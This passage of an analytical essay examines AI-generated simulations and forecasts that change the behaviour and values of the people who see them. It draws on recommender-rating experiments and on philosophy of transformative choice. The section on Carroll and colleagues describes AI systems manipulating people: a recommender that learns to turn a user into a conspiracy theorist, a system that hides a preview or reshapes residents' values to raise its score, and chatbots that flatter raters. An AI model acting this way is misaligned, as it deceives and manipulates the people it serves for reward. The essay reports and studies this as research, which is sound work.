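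All this assumes that simulated people respond to a forecast as real people do. If real people ignored the forecast in the first example, the published figure of 53.3% would be wrong by 6.7 points, while a simulation without the preview would have been exactly right. Repetition improves the forecast only if the real reaction is more than two-fifths as strong as the simulated one. Simulated people may also think too much alike, as one planner suspected of WhatIf's. If thousands of them abandon an exit at the same forecast, the simulation could show a sudden shift where a more varied crowd would change more gradually.

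### How to test it

Running more simulations can't show how real people respond to a preview. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends using simulated societies to suggest hypotheses and try out interventions before field experiments, not instead of them.

Researchers could measure the effect of a preview with a field experiment at graduation ceremonies. Before each ceremony, they would run the simulation in all three ways and seal the results. They would then print a preview in the programmes at half the venues, chosen at random, and count how many people used each exit at every venue. The difference between the two groups would measure the preview's effect, and researchers could compare it with the sealed results to see which method predicted it best.

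If the share of people using a particular exit typically varies by about 10 percentage points between similar venues, a trial with about 16 venues in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 63 venues in each group. Researchers can run this trial on ordinary departures, which happen every year, instead of waiting for a tornado, but people may respond differently to a forecast when they are frightened.

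Researchers could test the effect on staff more cheaply by checking whether training with simulations changes what coordinators do in drills, as Li, Das and Shirado suggest. In either experiment, researchers could also ask a model to forecast the effect of showing people its own forecast, which was missing from Vivalt's tests.

### When forecasts become training data

A published preview can also influence later forecasts. Developers train language models on text that may include official reports and news stories about them. If a report includes an estimate that a new exit cuts evacuation time by 23%, a later model trained on that report may repeat the figure. A planner who consults the model may take its answer as independent confirmation.

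Vivalt's checks suggest that models pick up published findings. The models recognised some results from papers that Vivalt had excluded because findings had appeared earlier, but they reported no memory of the results in the 39 papers that passed the initial screening. A model could probably pick up a simulated finding in the same way, although these checks didn't test that.

A published forecast can enter a language model's training data even if nobody acts on it, whereas Wisconsin's model for predicting school dropout was trained on pupils' actual outcomes.

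New measurements reduce the error that later models inherit from a published forecast. Suppose the new exit saves only 10% of the evacuation time, and each new model's forecast falls halfway between the last published forecast and the latest measurements. The forecasts would fall from 23% to 16.5%, then to 13.25%, and continue towards 10%. Without measurements, each model may repeat 23%. Emergencies are rare, so planners are least likely to get measurements for the events they most need to prepare for.

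Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, describe a similar process in government. Officials may accept a simulation as provisional, but once it enters the policy record, others can treat its output as an established baseline and calibrate later models against it. Developers may also train AI models on simulated consequences without publishing them first. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) used simulated long-term consequences to train language models to give safer answers, and the results beat the strongest alternative in over 70% of comparisons on average. If the simulation gets a consequence wrong, this training can pass the error directly to the model.

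Agencies can make these mistakes easier to trace by publishing the model, date and assumptions with each preview and marking which figures came from a simulation. Testers can also do as Vivalt did and test a model only against results that appeared after its training data ended.

### Forrester's simulated cities

In 1971 Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who had turned to social science, argued for using computer simulations in policymaking. He said that policymakers always rely on some model, usually one in their heads, and that a computer model at least lets others examine its assumptions and can reveal feedback that people overlook (Recht 2026, *Limits to Simulated Growth*).

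In Forrester's simulated cities, four well-meant programmes, including job training and low-cost housing, made urban decline worse. The housing attracted more people than the simulated economy could employ. His model of the whole world predicted collapse by 2071 unless governments curbed population growth and resource use. A team led by Dennis Meadows developed that work into *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 12 million copies.

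Recht suspects that the city simulation reflected Forrester's politics more than real cities. He draws on the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that letting people adjust a simulation makes it feel more real and trustworthy, whether or not it is accurate. Recht sees the same attraction in simulations that use language models. He reports that most of his students were comfortable with using simulated survey answers to train a prediction system, because its builders can test it on real people. Simulated answers become dangerous when they replace talking to people.

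Recht also says that the doom in *The Limits to Growth* did not happen. That is premature as a criticism of Forrester's world model, whose deadline for collapse is 2071. Even if no collapse happens by then, the book may have helped to prevent it, as its readers hoped. Forrester's model did not include people's reactions to the book, which 12 million people bought.

The case for AI simulations is strongest when officials have little other evidence. Nobody can run a trial of a stadium shooting, and a planner complained to Li, Das and Shirado that ordinary planning exercises assume a "blank human" and treat everyone as behaving alike. Vivalt points out that when no trial exists, an AI forecast only has to be better than the judgement officials would otherwise use. Using the simulation tool WhatIf also made planners argue about their assumptions, which partly addresses Harford's worry that people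 who get forecasts from a machine miss the benefit of working them out together.

Luo and colleagues want strict conditions on such uses, for two reasons. A good simulation of a crowd could help an attacker as well as a planner, and a bad one could mislead officials without anyone noticing, because nobody sees the results of the policies they reject. They propose three preconditions:

- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings.
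- The people being simulated should help to choose the scenarios, check the model and interpret its results.
- The record should name who made each important choice, someone other than the sponsor should validate the model, and those affected should have a way to challenge its use.

Meeting these conditions would be expensive for a small planning team that only wants to compare two positions for a barrier. But WhatIf's best finding supports the second condition. The team learned about the accessible exit by watching simulated people struggle to reach it, and a wheelchair user on the planning committee could probably have pointed out the problem sooner. Luo and colleagues' conditions seem right when a simulation's output will help justify a decision about people who had no part in it. An agency that plans to publish a preview should also state whether the simulated people had read the preview.

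## Previews that change the values used to judge them

The emergency planners who tested WhatIf wanted to reduce deaths both before and after they saw its simulations. Many decisions have no such fixed goal. Some people who think about the long-term future propose that humanity settle its values slowly, with AI help, before doing anything irreversible. Looking at simulated futures would be part of that process. A simulation could get every fact right and still change what its viewers want, as the garden video did for the family buying a house.

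A preview used this way can pass or fail three separate tests:

1. *The factual test.* The events it showed actually happen.
2. *The viewing test.* The chooser still wants the option after seeing the preview.
3. *The living test.* The chooser is still glad of the choice after living with it.

Someone who sees an accurate simulation of life on a remote farm may move there eagerly and hate it within a year, so the preview passes the factual and viewing tests but fails the living test. An accurate simulation of a baby's first three months may put off a couple who would have been delighted parents, so it fails the viewing test even though parenthood would have passed the living test. The family's video passed all three tests even though they bought a house they would have rejected the day before, because none of the tests measures what they wanted before they watched it.

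### Two futures that each look best once seen

Suppose an island must decide whether to build a port or a nature reserve on its last empty bay. The residents care about income and quiet, and score each out of 10. The port would give them 8 for income and 2 for quiet, and the reserve would give them 2 for income and 8 for quiet. If w is the share of weight they put on income, then

value = w × income + (1 − w) × quiet

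They start with equal weights, so they value both plans at 5. An AI system has prepared an accurate preview of each. The port's preview follows a family through their first year with a steady wage, and residents who watch it put 70% of the weight on income. The reserve's preview follows the same family through a year beside a quiet bay, and residents who watch it put 30% on income.

| Residents' values | Weight on income | Port | Reserve |
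|---|---|---|---|
| Before any preview | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After the port's preview | 70% | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| After the reserve's preview | 30% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

Each choice is *self-endorsing*, meaning that people who have seen its preview prefer it. If living beside a port keeps the weight on income at 70%, and living beside a reserve keeps it at 30%, both choices also pass the living test. Residents surveyed ten years later would value the plan they built at 6.2 and the other at 3.8, whichever plan that was.

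Showing both previews doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the second one moves people only half as far, because they watch it with priorities they have just formed. Residents who see the port first raise the weight they put on income from 50% to 70%, then lower it to 60%, and choose the port by 5.6 to 4.4. Those who see the reserve first end at 40% and choose the reserve by the same margin. The order decides the result for anyone who starts with a weight between 40% and 60%, including people who mildly preferred the plan shown second. If the second preview moved people further than the first, they would choose the plan shown last instead.

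The newspaper with three correct forecasts of a bank run had a similar problem, but its editor could prefer the forecast that led to the fewest runs. The islanders can't rank their two outcomes this way without first choosing a weight for income. Competition between forecasters wouldn't help either, because neither preview contains a false claim for a rival to correct.

The numbers are invented, but values do seem to adapt to the life people choose. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of their new country. Someone choosing between two countries might therefore come to endorse whichever one they pick. Merely making a choice can also change what people value. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which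 people valued an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preference was weak. Passing the living test is thus weaker evidence for a choice than it may seem.

### Paul and Pettigrew on choices that change the chooser

Philosophers discussed this problem before anyone proposed AI previews. L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes their core preferences or point of view. Her standard example is having a first child. Paul (2019) also uses the example of an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. A friend who has already become one explains that nobody can know beforehand what it is like.

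In the usual theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. If the value of becoming a parent depends largely on what parenthood is like, and a childless person can't know that, they don't have the value they need for the calculation.

Critics say the number can be estimated, though only roughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Harman points out that people who have cared for a much younger sibling have some evidence of what parenthood is like. Sharadin adds that anyone can find out that it involves little sleep and less money, and many people already know how those feel. Nomy Arpaly argues that people overlook details of their own futures because they lack imagination, just as most have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach.

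If Arpaly is right, a good preview could help a great deal by supplying the details. But Paul replied to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have undergone the transformation. By the same reasoning, a simulation vivid enough to teach viewers what a future is like would itself be a transformative experience, and would change them before they chose. A less vivid one would leave them without the crucial knowledge.

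That seems too stark. Most knowledge of this kind comes in degrees, as another critic, Kind, argues. Someone who looks after a friend's baby for a weekend learns something about parenthood without becoming a parent. The dilemma is more serious for an immersive simulation of a whole life than for a table of costs.

Another reply to Paul is that people can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe, and it seems rational to look. Paul answers that for a decision as personal as parenthood, people should assign the value themselves instead of taking it from other people's reports. Sarah Moss raises a more practical problem with such reports. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline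 one doesn't know that their own chance is 50%. An AI preview based on "people like you" would have the same problem, because its prediction would depend on which people it counted as similar.

Paul proposes choosing according to whether you want to discover who you would become. Agnes Callard objects that this gives no way to compare two discoveries, which is what the islanders need to do. She instead describes such choices as gradual. People who want to appreciate wine begin with only a vague idea of what they are trying to appreciate, and their reasons improve as they learn. Ruth Chang suggests that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can make themselves into someone for whom an option is right by committing to it. On this view, residents who were tied at 5 each could decide to be a port town. That would be a reasonable way to break a tie they knew about, but it doesn't apply if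 the order of the videos broke it for them.

#### A committee of past, present and future selves

Pettigrew answers that you should choose as if you were acting for a group of your past, present and future selves. You score each outcome by each self's values, then take a weighted average of the scores.

Suppose you are deciding whether to adopt a child. You would give adopting 4 by your present values and 9 by the values you would have as a parent. You would give staying childless 6, both now and later. If your present self has weight a, adopting scores

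4a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 5a

which is more than 6 if a is below 0.6. It can therefore be rational to adopt a child you don't currently want. Pettigrew says you owe your future selves some weight because your decision affects them, and may owe your past selves some if you are benefiting from sacrifices they made. He doesn't say exactly how much.

That gap is Burri's main complaint in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022). In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit it, partly because people may give more weight to selves who resemble their present one. Burri reverses the case. Fernanda wants the portraits now and knows she will later prefer charity, so by the same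 argument she should plan for the portraits. Burri thinks she might reasonably give more weight to her later, more generous values. The theory allows this too, and can count almost any answer as rational depending on the weights someone picks.

Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people. The method also requires scores from different selves to be on the same scale. If a parent's 9 means no more than a childless person's 6, the calculation above fails.

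A preview can change the scores you use to judge your options. Suppose an afternoon in a simulation leads you to raise your present score for adopting from 4 to 7. Adopting now wins whatever weights you choose, and the preview has removed the disagreement between your selves before you start the calculation. Pettigrew's main reason for consulting past selves is that they made sacrifices for you, but the person you were that morning, who scored adopting at 4, made none. His method works best if people score the options before they see the preview.

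Governments face the same question when they *nudge* people, for example by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew replies that if a nudge leads to a transformative choice, the person's later approval isn't enough to justify it, because the nudge helped shape the values behind that approval.

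### Whose values should an AI system serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in AI training. Developers usually train a system to score well on one fixed measure of what people want. In the paper's model, the system can change a person's state of mind, θ, and the score for an action, R_θ, depends on that state of mind.

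In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third recommendation, so the system learns to convert him. No policy is best under both Bob's original values and his values as a conspiracy theorist.

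They compare eight standards that a designer might use, and find a cost in each.

| Whose values count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their values at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Their values at the start | Can lock those values in, or make the later self miserable |
| The values they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on those values |
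| Their values at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Their values now, ignoring all later effects | Is short-sighted, and still rewards clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of values they could come to hold | Often rules out everything except inaction |

The first of these standards would be dangerous on the island. Residents would value their bay at 5.6 after seeing both previews, but at 6.2 after seeing only one. A system rewarded for their satisfaction would therefore do better by hiding one preview, and better still by making residents care only about income, since they would then value the port at 8. This resembles steering by a forecaster, except that the system raises its score by changing the people who do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues argue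 that the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is closest to using values at the end, in which case a chatbot could gain by flattering the raters.

Using the values people start with also causes problems, although it sounds safer. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system arrives, it will act to keep him believing in them. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it. A system designed to serve his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

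Idealised values, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, are one version of the "chosen as correct" standard, although they seem to avoid both problems. Someone must still decide which facts people would learn, in what order, and when they would stop thinking. On the island, those decisions could produce any weight on income from 30% to 70%. Pursuing idealised values can also lead a person away from them, as pursuing Derek's ambition did.

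The last standard in the table, the researchers' own, approves a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of values the person could come to hold. Suppose the empty bay scores 4 for both income and quiet. Residents who weight the two equally would prefer either plan to leaving the bay empty, by 5 to 4. But the port is worth only 3.8 to someone who puts 30% of the weight on income, and the reserve is worth only 3.8 to someone who puts 70% on it, so the rule rejects both. Oddly, it would accept a coin toss between them, because every version of the residents values the toss at 5 on average, even though half of those versions would dislike the result.

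These toy examples prove that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows everyone's values and how they change, which makes the problem easier than it really is. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose values are changing without a complete theory of how to do it. However, friends have the advantage that they are seldom rewarded according to how pleased the other person ends up.

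### Telling people what they will come to value

A system could tell people what they would value after thinking it over, without showing them a simulated future. People can make such a forecast come true by believing it. An islander who hears that a year of reflection would lead her to give income 70% of the weight may adopt that number without doing the reflection. She might also have adopted 30% if that had been the forecast.

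Experiments with recommender systems give some idea of how strong this effect can be. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether showing people a prediction of their rating changes the rating they give. An earlier account appeared in the proceedings of the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*.

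In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some read that a system predicted they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and others read that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw the high prediction before watching rated the episode 3.48 on average, and those who saw the low one rated it 2.78. A group that saw no prediction rated it 3.22.

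Showing the prediction after the episode had almost the same effect, with averages of 3.43 and 2.88. The prediction therefore probably changed how people decided to answer, rather than how much they enjoyed the programme as they watched. The living test could mislead for the same reason, because someone who remembers the forecast "you will be glad you moved" may give a more favourable answer without having enjoyed the move any more.

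When the researchers described the system as an early version making a tentative guess, the gap between high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant. People were responding partly to how reliable the system seemed. A label like this might therefore protect users of a new system, but it would be harder to use honestly for a system with an excellent record, whose forecasts people have most reason to adopt.

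A second experiment used a real recommender system and raised or lowered some of its predictions by 1.5 points. People shown raised predictions again gave higher ratings than people shown lowered ones, but those who saw the accurate prediction gave almost the same ratings as those who saw none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions with various distortions. On average, their ratings moved 0.35 points in the direction of the distortion for each point of distortion. A prediction that was 1.5 points too high therefore raised the rating by about half a point, so it appeared only about one point too high when compared with that rating.

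If m is the rating someone would give without any influence and p is the prediction, this result is roughly

rating = m + 0.35(p − m)

The only prediction that comes true is m. A system that corrected itself after each rating would approach m, with an error of 1.5 points falling to about 0.5 and then to 0.2. This is reassuring for jokes. But when the question is how to live, m may not stay the same, and people may have a much weaker sense of their own answer. If they fully accepted the system's prediction, 0.35 would become 1 and every prediction would come true.

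Language models can influence people's values through conversation as well. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) used one to help 30 people work out what they meant by respectful behaviour in a simulated orchard, or what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. Participants criticised examples, and the model suggested which features they seemed to care about and which others they might consider. A second model then used the conversation to predict their judgements of 50 new cases, and was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue.

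The conversation could have made the predictions more accurate in two ways. The natural interpretation is that reflection helped people explain themselves. Because participants judged the 50 cases after the conversation, it may also have moved their judgements towards the model's description of them. Blair and colleagues weren't testing the effect of displayed predictions, but a researcher could separate the two explanations by asking some participants to judge the cases before talking to the model.

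### Reflection or manipulation?

One view is that there is nothing to guard against when a preview is accurate, because people reflect in order to change their minds. A councillor might vote to close a day centre, visit it, and then want to keep it open because the visit showed her that she had underestimated what it meant to its users. On this view, a preview that does the same for a million people who could never visit improves their judgement, and holding them to their earlier values would preserve their ignorance.

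The opposing view is that a preview can be accurate and still influence people a great deal. Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Any preview must use one wording or the other, or put one of them first. It must also follow some people and leave out others. The councillor would have learned something equally true by spending the day with a family whose care visits the council had cut to pay for the centre.

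Carroll and colleagues further support this view by changing the story in the Bob example while keeping the mathematics the same. In some versions, the influence that seemed sinister becomes welcome, so a formula based only on which values people had, and when, can't distinguish a good teacher from a cult recruiter.

Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should keep changes in people's values coherent, grounded in evidence, free of manipulation and acceptable on reflection to the people whose values change. These are sensible aims, but the last one repeats the viewing test, and "free of manipulation" assumes we can already tell manipulation from other kinds of influence, which is the point in dispute.

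The sceptics seem right that no neutral standard can settle every case, but that doesn't make all changes equally suspect. A resident who now cares more about income can say that she hadn't realised how many families were behind on their rent, and others can check whether that is true and whether it matters. Nobody would defend a preference for the port by saying that the port's video came first. If a change depends on something the chooser wouldn't accept as a reason, she has good grounds, by her own standards, to distrust it. This test rules out some kinds of influence without anyone having to decide how much income should matter.

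### What safeguards can do

The simplest precaution is to record people's values before they see a preview. The islanders would write down how they weigh income against quiet, and could later see that a preview had shifted that weighting by 20 points. Without the record, they might sincerely believe they had always held their new values. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people about their preferences changes those preferences, so the record is an imperfect baseline, though still much better than memory.

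Letting the record of people's earlier priorities decide would lock in whatever they had failed to consider. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He is easy to sympathise with, but a young reactionary could leave the same instruction. The record is more useful for showing when someone's priorities have moved a long way, in which case they should be able to say what they learned that moved them.

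Researchers could instead correct the distortion statistically afterward. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes an algorithm that adjusts ratings people gave after seeing a recommendation. This is feasible when a researcher knows how far each displayed number was off. But nobody knows the correct weight to give income, so there is no baseline for measuring how far a preview has distorted it.

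Random order stops a designer from choosing the sequence that favours the port, but for a single person or committee it only replaces the designer's choice with a coin toss. It is much more informative with a large group. If 1,000 islanders all start with between 40% and 60% of their weight on income, and half see the port preview first and half the reserve preview, each option will get 500 votes. Anyone who compares the votes by order will see that the order decided every vote. The islanders would then know, before building anything, that they had no settled preference to discover.

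Showing different previews to different groups measures how far each preview can move people, though it can't show which group is right. One group would see only the port and another only the reserve, and the islanders would compare the weights the two groups assign. The groups could then swap previews. In the example, the gap between them would fall from 40 points to 20 after the swap, so half of the original difference would come from having seen only one side and half from the order in which they saw the two previews.

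Such a trial needs about 32 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the sitcom experiment, and about 280 per group for an effect a third as large. A cabinet is too small for this, but a ministry could test its previews on members of the public before showing them to the cabinet.

A further group should see no preview. Otherwise, if the port group ends at 70% and the reserve group at 30%, the islanders can't tell whether both previews influenced people or only one did. In the sitcom experiment, comparison with a group that saw no prediction suggested that the low prediction had the larger effect. Carroll and colleagues similarly define an AI system's influence by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

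The group that saw no previews does not necessarily express people's real values. Its members may know very little about either plan, and they have still been reading newspapers and talking to their neighbours, some of whom want to sell land to the port. Comparing their answers with those of people who saw the previews shows what the previews changed, but not whether the change was an improvement.

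Unlike the other safeguards, reversible choices let people live with a decision's effects before committing to it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching big decisions through small, reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. The island could lease the bay to a small ferry operator for five years before building a port. If residents hated the noise, they could end the lease.

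But a trial also changes the people who will judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a series of coffees and dinners can transform someone through love, though no single one does. After five years with the ferry, residents might give income 70% of the weight in their decision and vote to build the port, while five years with a temporary reserve would have led the same people to vote for a permanent one. In either case, they could legally reverse the decision but would no longer want to.

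If the island had two bays, it could reduce this problem by running one trial in each and letting residents of each spend time at the other. It could also decide in advance that the lease will end unless a large majority renews it. The ballot could show the weights residents recorded at the start, so that voters would have to decide whether they had learned something about the port or merely got used to it.
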